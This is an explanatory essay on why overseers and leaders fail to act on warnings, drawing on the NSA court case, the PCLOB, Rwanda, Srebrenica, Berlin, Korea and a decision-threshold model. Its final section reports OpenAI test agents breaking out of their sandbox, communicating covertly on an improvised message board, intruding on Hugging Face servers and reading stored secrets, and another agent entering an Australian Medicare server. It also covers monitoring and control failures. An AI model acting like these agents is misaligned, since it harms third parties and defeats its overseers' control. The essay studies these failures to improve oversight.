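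Walton allowed collection to continue because the government insisted that the programme was vital and the court had previously found it lawful under suitable rules. He suspended only the searches, which made a mistaken suspension less dangerous because the records would still be available in an emergency. He also put the burden on the NSA, which could not resume normal searches until the government had restored the court's confidence. The agency therefore no longer benefited from delay.

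The NSA reviewed its systems, changed its software and retrained its staff. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, says in *DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence Community Documents Regarding Collection Under Section 501* that the court lifted the case-by-case requirement in September 2009. But that month the NSA told the court about several more instances of mishandled data, according to Homan and Kincaid's (2014) case summary. In November Walton found that the agency's reports on its handling of the data were still not detailed enough, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

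The court's power over the programme changed the NSA's behaviour, although not completely. But the court was poorly placed to detect violations. They had continued for almost 32 months before it learned of them, and it learned from the violator. Walton wrote that the court had to rely heavily on the government to monitor the programme. Rockefeller had the opposite problem, because he had received a warning but had no power to act on it.

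### A board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) can examine classified counterterrorism programmes but cannot order an agency to stop one. It relies on investigation, advice and publicity. In January 2014 it concluded that the NSA had no valid legal basis for collecting telephone records in bulk, according to Hunton's *PCLOB Report Concludes NSA’s Bulk Collection of Customer Phone Records Unlawful*. Congress voted to end the bulk collection in 2015. The board probably contributed to that decision, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the public outcry after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked details of the programme in 2013.

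The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 President Donald Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. Travis LeBlanc, one of the three removed, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board could not conduct board-level business without a quorum. Its staff continue to publish under rules the full board adopted in October 2024.

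Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the board's staff published a largely favourable study of Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant, in April 2026. The staff also warned that the FBI might be searching this material for Americans' information too rarely. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union called the study the product of a single member and said that nobody should take it seriously. The board's spokesperson defended the staff's work as professional.

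In late November 2026, Williams was still the only board member named on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page. The page also presents a report that found an FBI process for ranking terrorist threats lacking in rigour, so the staff have not become wholly uncritical. But an overseer that depends on publicity needs outsiders to trust its findings, and findings are easier to trust when members from both parties have agreed to them.

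The removals are still before the courts. In May 2025 Walton, the judge who had restricted the NSA's searches in 2009, ruled that Trump had illegally fired LeBlanc and another member, Edward Felten. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* reports that Walton wrote that the power to fire members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee. On 1 July an appeals court suspended his ruling (D.C. Circuit, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). It then put the case on hold while the Supreme Court considered Trump v. Slaughter, a dispute over the removal of agency heads (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025).

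*DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports that the appeals judges took up the case again after the Supreme Court had ruled. The fired members' lawyer argued that Congress had deliberately made the board independent of the president (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). By then the board had been without a quorum for about 22 months, and it will have missed that much formal work even if the members eventually win.

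### Peacekeepers who needed permission

UN peacekeeping missions monitor ceasefires and report violations. Unlike a committee, they also have soldiers at the scene, but in Rwanda and Bosnia those soldiers depended on decisions made elsewhere.

On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN force in Rwanda, sent UN headquarters a cable reporting a warning from an informant who trained a militia. The informant had received orders to register all the Tutsi, Rwanda's main minority, in the capital, Kigali. He suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them, and said that the militia could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. He also offered to reveal a cache of at least 135 weapons, which Dallaire planned to seize within 36 hours.

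UN headquarters in New York refused, saying the raid would exceed the force's mandate, according to the independent inquiry that reported to the UN in December 1999. Officials there told Dallaire and the UN's senior civilian in Rwanda to take the information to President Juvénal Habyarimana, whose own party was linked to the militia, and to inform the Belgian, French and American ambassadors. Habyarimana was to report within 48 hours on what he had done. He promised to investigate, but the inquiry found that the UN did not press the matter adequately.

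The mandate was open to interpretation. The force was supposed to help secure a weapons-free area in Kigali, and Dallaire thought this covered seizing weapons. The inquiry concluded that officials who doubted this should have taken the warning to the Security Council, which could have changed the mandate. Dallaire had also tried to settle the question in advance by sending New York draft rules in November 1993 that would have let the troops use force against crimes against humanity, but headquarters never formally answered.

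Officials had reasons for caution. Twenty-four Pakistani peacekeepers had died in Somalia in June 1993 after an inspection of weapons stores, and 18 American soldiers had died there in October. Dallaire's force was small and poorly equipped. His informant had also warned of a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw. In April 1994, soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers and Belgium withdrew, as the informant had warned, and the Security Council cut the force to about 270. The inquiry estimated that about 800,000 people died in the genocide.

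Seizing one cache would probably not have prevented killing on that scale, because the killers did much of it with machetes. It might have disrupted the militia's preparations or provoked the attack on the Belgians three months early. But the warning justified more than a visit to the president, and asking the Security Council for a clearer mandate would not have put any soldiers at risk.

In July 1995, a few hundred lightly armed Dutch peacekeepers were guarding Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia that the Security Council had declared a "safe area" in 1993. They could ask for NATO aircraft, but NATO could bomb only if both its own commanders and the UN approved, an arrangement officials called the "dual key". The UN secretary-general's report of November 1999 describes what happened after Bosnian Serb forces attacked on 6 July.

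Over the next few days, UN commanders discouraged or turned down Dutch requests for air support. On the evening of 10 July Bernard Janvier, the UN's military commander for the former Yugoslavia, considered another request but decided to wait, partly because the advance seemed to have stopped. The next morning the Dutch expected air strikes, while officers further up the chain were waiting for a properly submitted request. NATO aircraft that had been in the air since early morning had to return to Italy to refuel.

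Janvier and Yasushi Akashi, the UN's senior civilian in the region, approved the request shortly after noon. At about 2:40 p.m. the aircraft dropped two bombs. The Serbs threatened to kill Dutch soldiers they had captured, and the UN called off further attacks. The town fell that afternoon, and over the following days Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys.

Requiring two approvals lengthened the delay, but the UN's reluctance mattered at least as much. After NATO air strikes in May, the Serbs had taken hundreds of peacekeepers hostage, and UN leaders had come to see air power as a last resort. After Srebrenica fell, the UN gave its military commanders the authority to approve air strikes and pulled troops out of exposed positions. When a shell killed dozens of people at a Sarajevo market on 28 August, the UN and NATO approved a bombing campaign that began within two days.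 The UN had simplified the decision and reduced the risk of peacekeepers being taken hostage at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed.

### What each lever needs

| Lever | How an overseer uses it | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Tells the public or a legislature about the violation | Freedom to disclose, credible evidence and an audience that can act |
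| Money | Refuses funds or attaches conditions to them | Enough informed votes, and a violator who cannot find the money elsewhere |
| Veto | Withholds a consent that the activity requires | Accurate information before the activity starts |
| Suspension | Halts all or part of an activity until somebody fixes it | Legal power, a way to check obedience and a plan for emergencies |
| Referral | Passes the case to a body with more power | A recipient who is independent, able to act and bound by a deadline |

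These options differ most in what happens if nobody takes further action. After a public statement or a referral, the violation continues until somebody else acts, as it did when Dallaire took the warning to Habyarimana, whereas a veto or a suspension stops the activity until the overseer lifts it. A veto is therefore powerful against a harmful activity but dangerous when it blocks the response to one, as the UN's veto over NATO air strikes did at Srebrenica.

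A legislature that sets budgets once a year cannot use them to stop a harm that is hours away. Suspension can be quick, but it works only if the organization being overseen obeys. The court relied on the NSA to block the NSA's own analysts, and a regulator who orders a company to withdraw an AI model would similarly depend on the company's engineers.

Giving overseers stronger powers also has serious drawbacks, including the risk of leaks. Each additional person who knows about a surveillance programme could expose it, and its targets may learn from a public objection how to avoid it. However, legislators can consult lawyers and technical staff with security clearances without telling the public. The administration's decision in 2006 to brief the full committees suggests that security had not required limiting the original briefings to so few people.

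Operational independence is a better argument. Judges and legislators are usually worse than practitioners at running an operation, and they may not see the harm that a halt would cause. But an overseer can respect that expertise and still ask for evidence of results. Walton's order left collection alone and provided for emergencies, but it also made the government justify its claims. The NSA had cited 275 reports sent to the FBI and three preliminary investigations that followed. Walton did not find the mere opening of an investigation "particularly significant" and demanded sworn evidence of the programme's value.

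Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer, because overseers have their own political interests. A majority can protect its own side, as Rockefeller accused the committee's chairman of doing, or it could halt a useful programme to embarrass an opponent. A stronger privacy board would have been open to misuse too. If it had held the power to suspend surveillance, removing three members would have left that power either with the one member the president had kept or, under the quorum rule, with nobody. A quorum stops one person from misusing the board's powers, but it also lets anyone who can empty the seats prevent those powers from being used. A legislature that gives an overseer strong powers also has to decide who holds them when the seats are empty.

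## Why do people who receive a good warning still wait?

Leaders who have the power to act on a warning often wait anyway. George and Holl, who studied why governments miss chances to prevent wars, argued that accepting a warning brings a "penalty", which is having to decide what to do about it. If every option is expensive or divides the government, it is easier to doubt the warning or ask for more evidence, largely regardless of how good the information is.

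People who warn and people who respond also have reasons to prefer different timing. Early action tends to be cheaper and leaves more options, so a warning is worth more the sooner it arrives. But a leader who responds early spends money and political support on a danger that may never come, and so has reason to postpone hard choices. George and Holl describe this as a conflict between the logic of warning and the logic of response.

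### Berlin and Korea

In 1948 the United States, Britain and France were occupying western Berlin and supplying it through the Soviet zone of Germany, which surrounded the city. On 5 March General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, warned Washington that war might come suddenly. Most intelligence officers at the American commands in Germany thought the Soviet Union was not ready for war. At the start of April, Soviet authorities began to restrict Western military trains.

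On 2 April Robert Lovett, the acting secretary of state, cabled that Clay expected another Soviet move within a few weeks. Clay wanted to "sit tight" until then and did not favour any government action. A telegram from Berlin the same day, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, reported that food for about two million residents was still arriving. Its writer feared the effect of any public statement about evacuating Americans.

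In George and Holl's account, taking the warnings of a Berlin blockade seriously would have forced Washington to decide how much it would risk for the city. The Truman administration still had not settled whether to force its way through, negotiate or leave when the Soviet Union closed the land and water routes to West Berlin on 24 June 1948. Two days later the administration began a stopgap airlift, which kept the city supplied until the blockade ended in May 1949.

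The telegrams make Clay's caution look more reasonable than that account suggests. Food was still moving, and Clay doubted that the French would hold firm. But while it waited in public, the administration had about 12 weeks to decide in private what it would do if the food stopped.

The warnings about Korea were weaker. American combat troops had left South Korea in 1949, and in January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly described a Pacific defence line that did not include it. According to Station HYPO's *Start of Korean War* (2025), the CIA reported early in 1950 that North Korea was capable of invading, but there was no reliable information about its intentions. Citizendium's *Intelligence on the Korean War*, an online encyclopedia article, says South Korea's defence ministry warned on 10 May of troops massing at the border, and June reports described civilians being removed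 from the area. North Korea invaded on 25 June.

Believing the warning would have forced Washington to choose between defending South Korea, which it had not planned to do, and openly abandoning it. President Harry Truman chose to defend it within a week of the invasion. This supports George and Holl's argument, because South Korea was no more valuable in late June than in May, but Truman could no longer avoid the choice. The invasion also changed how Washington judged Soviet intentions, so the case does not prove their argument.

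American code-breakers gave no warning of the North Korean invasion because Korea was too low a priority for them to monitor steadily. Citizendium reports that they intercepted some North Korean messages until April 1950 because the operators used Soviet procedures, and stopped once they knew the senders were not Soviet. A government with no plan to defend South Korea had little reason to assign scarce listening posts to it, so the lack of a plan probably weakened the warning too.

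American leaders were surprised again four months later, when China entered the war in force (Rose, 2001, *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*). Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu* says India had warned them, and attributes the failure to the management of intelligence, not its collection or analysis. By then, believing the warning would have meant halting an advance that seemed to be winning the war.

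### Too much noise, or too little detail?

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the research organisation RAND, explained the surprise at Pearl Harbor differently in a 1962 book. She distinguished signals, the clues to the real danger, from noise, the mass of clues that point elsewhere. According to the publisher's page, Stanford University Press' *Pearl Harbor*, the clues were scattered among several agencies. Some were lost among signs of a Japanese move south or into Siberia, bureaucracy delayed others, and secrecy rules suppressed the rest.

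The economist Thomas Schelling observed in the book's foreword that people seldom manage to act boldly until they are certain the crisis has come, and by then it is usually too late. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes the foreword.

Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that no reorganisation could solve the problem, even one that improved how information is sorted and shared. Besides the noise, evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Betts blamed major failures mainly on leaders' psychology, and thought that most proposed cures create new problems. For example, a government that always plans for the worst case will exhaust itself on false alarms.

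Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, tested such explanations by comparing successful attacks with foiled ones. Studying only failures cannot show why some attacks are prevented, because scattered clues and sceptical leaders may be just as common in those cases. START, a terrorism research consortium, summarises Dahl's 2013 book as finding that preventing an attack depends on precise information about that attack and leaders willing to listen and act. According to a review from Air University Press, Dahl therefore rejects the common view that Washington had enough intelligence before Pearl Harbor and simply misunderstood it.

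In *Warnings Unheeded, Again*, Dahl (2020) applied this to COVID-19. The US director of national intelligence warned of a pandemic in January 2019, but the same testimony covered cyber threats, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change, and a leader cannot act on everything. President Donald Trump's first briefing on the virus, on 23 January 2020, played down how deadly it was. On 7 February Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that it was deadlier than severe flu, but he still took no decisive action.

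Dahl criticises Trump's response to COVID-19 but points out that many other countries and American states were also slow. According to Ikani's (2024) review of Dahl's 2023 book, *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure*, the book claims that another president would have done no better without earlier and more specific warning. Dahl also wants intelligence agencies to "push harder" when leaders ignore them. Other scholars worry that analysts who push for a response will shape their findings to suit it.

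Dahl is probably right that a leader cannot tell from a broad warning which day to act, but such a warning can justify preparing. In response to general warnings that Russia wanted sensitive technology, Norway's parliament gave the government broad powers to intervene in business deals. Less than three years later, in March 2021, the government used them to block the sale of Bergen Engines to a Russian buyer, as Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie recount in an essay for KCSI, a British centre for intelligence studies. In *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, Proctor (2025) reviews the 16 case studies that Grønning and Stenslie edited and finds that they generally support Dahl, but that the Bergen case shows broad warnings can also be highly effective.

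Dahl's explanation is weakest where it relies on leaders being "receptive." If historians call leaders receptive because they acted, receptivity cannot explain why they acted. Roméo Dallaire's 1994 cable from Rwanda was specific, but UN headquarters still refused to allow a raid, and calling the officials unreceptive does little to explain why. George and Holl's penalty, meaning what a leader would have to give up by believing the warning, explains more because historians can identify it without relying on the outcome.

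### Grading a warning in parts

Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that calling a warning a success or a failure hides where it went wrong. Her typology separately grades the analysis of the threat, the process of delivering the warning, and the politics of how leaders receive it, each on a five-step scale from full success to complete failure. She illustrates it with three cases.

| Case | Analysis | Process | Politics |
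|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the UK | significant failure | complete failure | significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | full success | significant failure | moderate success/failure |
| EU before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | moderate success/failure | near success | significant failure |

In the American case, intelligence agencies knew by 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic National Committee's network. An FBI agent telephoned the committee that September, and the operator transferred him to a help desk. An employee who later took a call doubted that the agent worked for the FBI. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and WikiLeaks published the committee's emails in July. In the European case, the warnings came from Polish and Swedish ministers and reached foreign ministers in time for them to discuss the danger, but many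 dismissed the Poles and Swedes as hawks.

The grades are one scholar's judgements from public records. On the political scale, a government that refuses to act and one that has no workable options can both receive the worst grade, though these problems need different solutions. Ikani also counts the American warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a full success because the Biden administration understood and accepted it. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* agrees that the warning succeeded but says the policy response did not match its urgency. That criticism is compatible with Ikani's grade, which covers only the warning.

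### Agreeing who acts, and on what evidence

James Wirtz, an American scholar of surprise attacks, proposes four links between analysts and those who must act, in an essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank:

- Plans should need no more notice than analysts can realistically give.
- Everyone should agree beforehand who receives a warning and who acts on it.
- Analysts and officials should build trust by explaining their limits and aims to each other.
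- Officials should accept that they will rarely receive a prediction of a specific event.

Anyone can check the first two links on paper before a crisis. Israel's 1973 war plans would have failed the first check. Trust is harder to test in advance, and the last link requires officials to act while they are still unsure, which they find hardest.

*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes American officers who tried to define "unambiguous warning" for a war plan. After more than 90 minutes, they disagreed more than when they began. Copple argues that plans that require unmistakable evidence encourage commanders to keep looking for it, and that armed forces should plan to act on ambiguous warnings. How ambiguous a warning can be and still justify a response depends on the response's drawbacks and benefits.

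### How sure is sure enough?

The simple decision threshold of *C/L*, the cost of acting divided by the loss from the harm, assumes that a response prevents the whole loss. Most responses prevent only a share of it, *e*. If *p* is the probability of harm, waiting has an expected loss of *pL*, and acting has an expected loss of *C + p(1 − e)L*. Acting is better when

*p > C/(eL)*

The example below compares an unprepared responder with a prepared one, leaving aside what the preparation itself costs.

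| | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting, *C* | 10 | 2 |
| Loss from the harm, *L* | 100 | 100 |
| Share of the loss averted, *e* | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Decision threshold | 20% | 2.5% |
| Expected loss from waiting when *p* is 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Expected loss from acting when *p* is 10% | 15 | 4 |

With the same warning and a 10% chance of harm, the unprepared responder is right to wait and the prepared one is right to act. Urging the unprepared responder to be bolder would increase the expected loss, even though their hesitation may look like timidity. They need a cheaper or more effective response. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response* finds that systems for predicting conflict are seldom connected to actions designed to prevent it, so their users are in the same position as the unprepared responder.

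Waiting also changes the threshold for acting, because a late response usually averts less. Suppose an attack is coming, and each week the evidence doubles its estimated probability while the share of the loss that an unprepared responder can avert falls by seven percentage points.

| Week | Probability of attack | Share averted by acting now | Unprepared responder's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
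| 0 | 3% | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 6% | 43% | 23% |
| 2 | 12% | 36% | 28% |
| 3 | 24% | 29% | 34% |
| 4 | 48% | 22% | 45% |

The prepared responder, whose threshold is 2.5%, acts in week 0 and averts 80% of the loss. The unprepared responder's threshold starts at 20%. The probability passes 20% in week 3, but by then the threshold has risen to 34%, so this responder doesn't act until week 4 and averts 22% of the loss. Demanding near-certainty makes sense only when acting costs almost as much as it would save.

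This model leaves out the value of waiting for information. Suppose the unprepared responder faces a 30% chance of harm, and a report due tomorrow will show whether the harm will occur. Acting today has an expected loss of 25. If a day's delay reduces *e* only from 0.5 to 0.45, waiting for the report and acting only if necessary has an expected loss of 19.5, so waiting is better even though 30% is above the threshold. If the delay reduces *e* to 0.2, waiting has an expected loss of 27, so acting today is better. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models a similar choice, in which an analyst can alert a superior now or wait until more is known. A responder who waits should therefore be able to say what information they expect, when it will arrive and how much the delay will weaken the response.

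The model also leaves out blame. It is easy to see who ordered an expensive response to an attack that never came, but many people share the blame when nobody acts on a warning. If fear of blame makes a cost of 10 feel like 20, the unprepared responder's threshold rises to 40%. Fear of blame can also lower the threshold, particularly just after a disaster, when officials worry about being the next to miss something.

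### Does hindsight make warnings look clearer than they were?

People who know how a story ended tend to think the ending was easier to foresee. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war. Those he told the outcome judged it more likely than people who did not know it.

The same problem affects histories of warning. Patton (2002), who had worked on Korea in the early 1950s, replied to Rose in *A Personal Perspective*, calling Rose's account unbalanced and unjust to the analysts of the time. CIA's *The Korean War Controversy* says it is still controversial whether the agency warned of the 1950 invasion, and that the reality is complex. According to Ikani, only 14% of 905 international relations scholars polled before Russia seized Crimea thought annexation likely.

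Hindsight weakens the case that American leaders had a clear warning about Korea. It weakens the case for Berlin less, because Lovett recorded 12 weeks before the blockade that Clay expected another Soviet move. Documents written before the event are much better evidence than memories collected afterwards, although historians still choose which documents to quote.

The decision threshold also makes the objection about hindsight less important, because a probability of a few per cent is enough to justify a minor precaution. Without hindsight, such a probability is much easier to establish than the clear warning a critic needs to argue that leaders should have known an attack was coming. Acheson could not have known in May 1950 that North Korea would invade, but the CIA's report that it had the ability to do so was reason enough to discuss what Washington would do.

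### Do frequent alarms teach people to ignore them?

A false alarm can weaken a warner's influence, as Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, learned. The Israeli command rated an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did that October, but no attack came in May. According to a note by Betts, Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and could not persuade his colleagues when he was right.

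Egypt had also made its preparations look routine. Copple describes yearly exercises near the Suez Canal, beginning in the late 1960s, that accustomed Israeli analysts to seeing extra troops there. Two days before the 1973 attack, Egypt publicly released some reservists. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, Wohlstetter found that earlier signs of an attack had similarly lowered America's guard before Pearl Harbor.

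False alarms do not affect everyone equally. Ikani reports that France and Germany doubted American warnings about Ukraine in 2022 partly because American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq's weapons two decades earlier. British intelligence had also been wrong about Iraq, but the British government still acted on the warnings about Ukraine. Because these are individual cases, we can't separate the effect of an earlier false alarm from other reasons for doubt, such as France and Germany's ties to Russia.

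Some apparent false alarms are successes. If a country prepares because of a warning and the attacker then calls off the attack, the analysts seem to have been wrong. Grønning and Stenslie point out that analysts can lose trust this way just as they do after a real false alarm. They can limit that loss by stating a probability and keeping a record, since about nine in ten warnings given at 10% should not come true.

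People who ignore frequent alarms may also be making a sensible choice, because responding to every alarm can lose more than ignoring them all. Suppose ten alarms arrive and one is real. With the figures above, an unprepared responder loses 150 by acting on all ten and 100 by ignoring them. A prepared responder who acts on all ten loses 40. Even if fatigue meant that the prepared response averted only 50% of the loss instead of 80%, the total would be 70, still less than the 100 lost by ignoring the alarms.

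## Have AI companies acted on what their own monitors found?

AI companies watch for customers who misuse their products and, increasingly, for models that misbehave. In three cases at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, documents now show when most of the steps between the first sign and the response happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems after staff had seen signs of trouble three times before. In August 2026, OpenAI found that a model had got into an Australian government server, and it took four weeks to tell the government. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user but did not tell the police, and the following February that user committed the killings in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

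### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can hack. The test used agents, which are models that can run programs and take actions by themselves, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately in a closed environment without internet access, but they got out. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

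| Date | What staff knew | What they did | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | Nothing that OpenAI describes | 46 |
| 27 June | ExploitGym agents were using the message board to move through the network | Let the test run | 14 |
| 5 July | Somebody had administrator control of shared software | Opened a security incident, took the software offline and rebuilt it | 6 |
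| 7 July | The rebuilt software blocked the known routes | Restarted the tests | 4 |

By late May, an internal team had seen agents break the rules against communicating and going online. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told.

Staff had their clearest chance to prevent the intrusion on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted them to suspicious activity and they traced it to ExploitGym. The agents were cooperating, which the test did not allow, and probing the network around them. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. An alarm during a hacking test can look like a sign that the test is working, because the test is supposed to produce hacking. With 14 days left, the staff had plenty of time to act, but they seem to have had no rule that a test stops when an agent leaves its boundaries.

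A week later the agents were so active that the shared software crashed, which led to another alert. Responders treated what they found as an ordinary break-in. They revoked the agents' credentials, closed the holes they knew about and rebuilt the software, which happened to erase the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July agents were on the internet again, and later that day they had a new message board.

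According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. On-call responders had identified it eight days earlier, but the information did not reach the people who decided to restart the tests. OpenAI says this happened because misbehaving agents do not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents, and recognising them can take several specialist teams. It has promised clearer rules on who must respond and who may stop a test or approve a restart, which suggests that staff were unsure of this in July.

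OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". The evidence better supports "should have", since responders needed only hours to stop the test once they tried.

On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. By 14:43 agents had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI reported that the whole model family was shut down by 23 July, but it then found one more running copy and shut it down on 29 July.

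The 19 July alert concerned OpenAI's own network, and nobody at the company had yet connected it with Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and the two companies shared what they knew. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had by then detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, because the company did not know about the break-in for a week.

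OpenAI partly agrees. It had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but OpenAI had already used hindsight to improve the monitors during its retrospective review, so the estimate could be too favourable. A page also helps only if the person who receives it stops the test, and on 27 June the person on call did not. In the most serious cases, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, which is probably the more important change.

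### Disputes over OpenAI's account

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined transcripts from about 1,300 agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. The two organisations' agreement with OpenAI covered only what the agents did, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July. It excluded the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Almost all the information about what staff knew in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI.

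Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI included none of its employees' reasoning in its postmortem. This is a serious gap, because outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff who let the test run on 27 June misread the alert, lacked the authority to stop the test or worried about delaying it.

Some OpenAI employees blame the release schedule. Two of them warned top executives by email months before the intrusion that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. The employees spoke anonymously, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its reporters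 saw the messages. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, and also that it needs "to move faster" on security.

A general warning like this was a reason to extend monitoring to the tests, which OpenAI did after the intrusion, but executives could not have used it to decide which test to stop. If executives had made it clear that tests must not be delayed, on-call staff would also have had reason to demand stronger evidence before stopping one.

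David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency before resigning, says the company fixes problems only once they emerge. He also cited an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware (*Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*).

OpenAI has since acted on some warnings at considerable expense. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that in August the company was still pausing some work on models and had delayed the release of one called Astra. DT Next reports that in late September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet. OpenAI had apparently become more willing to pause work or withhold a model,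 though its controls were still unreliable.

### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI went back through records of billions of earlier test and training runs and found an older break-in. In June, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then got into the server behind the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes aggregate figures on the national health insurance scheme.

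The harm seems to have been small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

The best record of the delays comes from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order:

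- **18 June.** The agent gets into the portal, in the early morning of 19 June in eastern Australia. Nobody notices.
- **12 August.** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in.
- **10 September.** At 2:42 a.m. Australian time, OpenAI emails a public address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, collects tip-offs about security flaws.
- **11 September.** Staff see the email at 2:12 p.m. in what the agency calls a "daily sweep", almost 36 hours after it arrived.
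- **14 September.** After a weekend, they begin to check whether the flaw is real.
- **15 September.** The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber security.

News reports differ on the first two dates. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) puts the break-in on 18 July, but the released documents and other reports all give June. The review that found the break-in began after the July intrusion at Hugging Face, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* also says OpenAI learned of it in August.

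OpenAI says it waited to tell the Australian agencies because it wanted to give them a detailed account once it had finished investigating. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a website that collects reports of AI misbehaviour. Waiting for certainty added little, because the agent had done its damage in June and the main use of a warning in August was to let the government fix the flaw before somebody else found it. Only the server's owner could fix it, and a short message describing the flaw would have been enough.

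On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases. Tom's Hardware could not find the Medicare break-in among them, probably because OpenAI publishes cases that affect outsiders more slowly, for security reasons. It makes sense to delay publication while a vulnerability is unfixed, but for the same reason a company should tell the affected system's owner immediately.

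The Australian government also lost time. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. OpenAI's email had offered a briefing, but Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September. According to KBIA, Gallagher said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI that day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about the email for nine days.

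Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that its procedures were not good enough. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese also ordered an inquiry into why the government's own systems had missed the break-in. A phone call from OpenAI to the national cyber agency in August would probably have avoided most of the delay on both sides.

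### Tumbler Ridge

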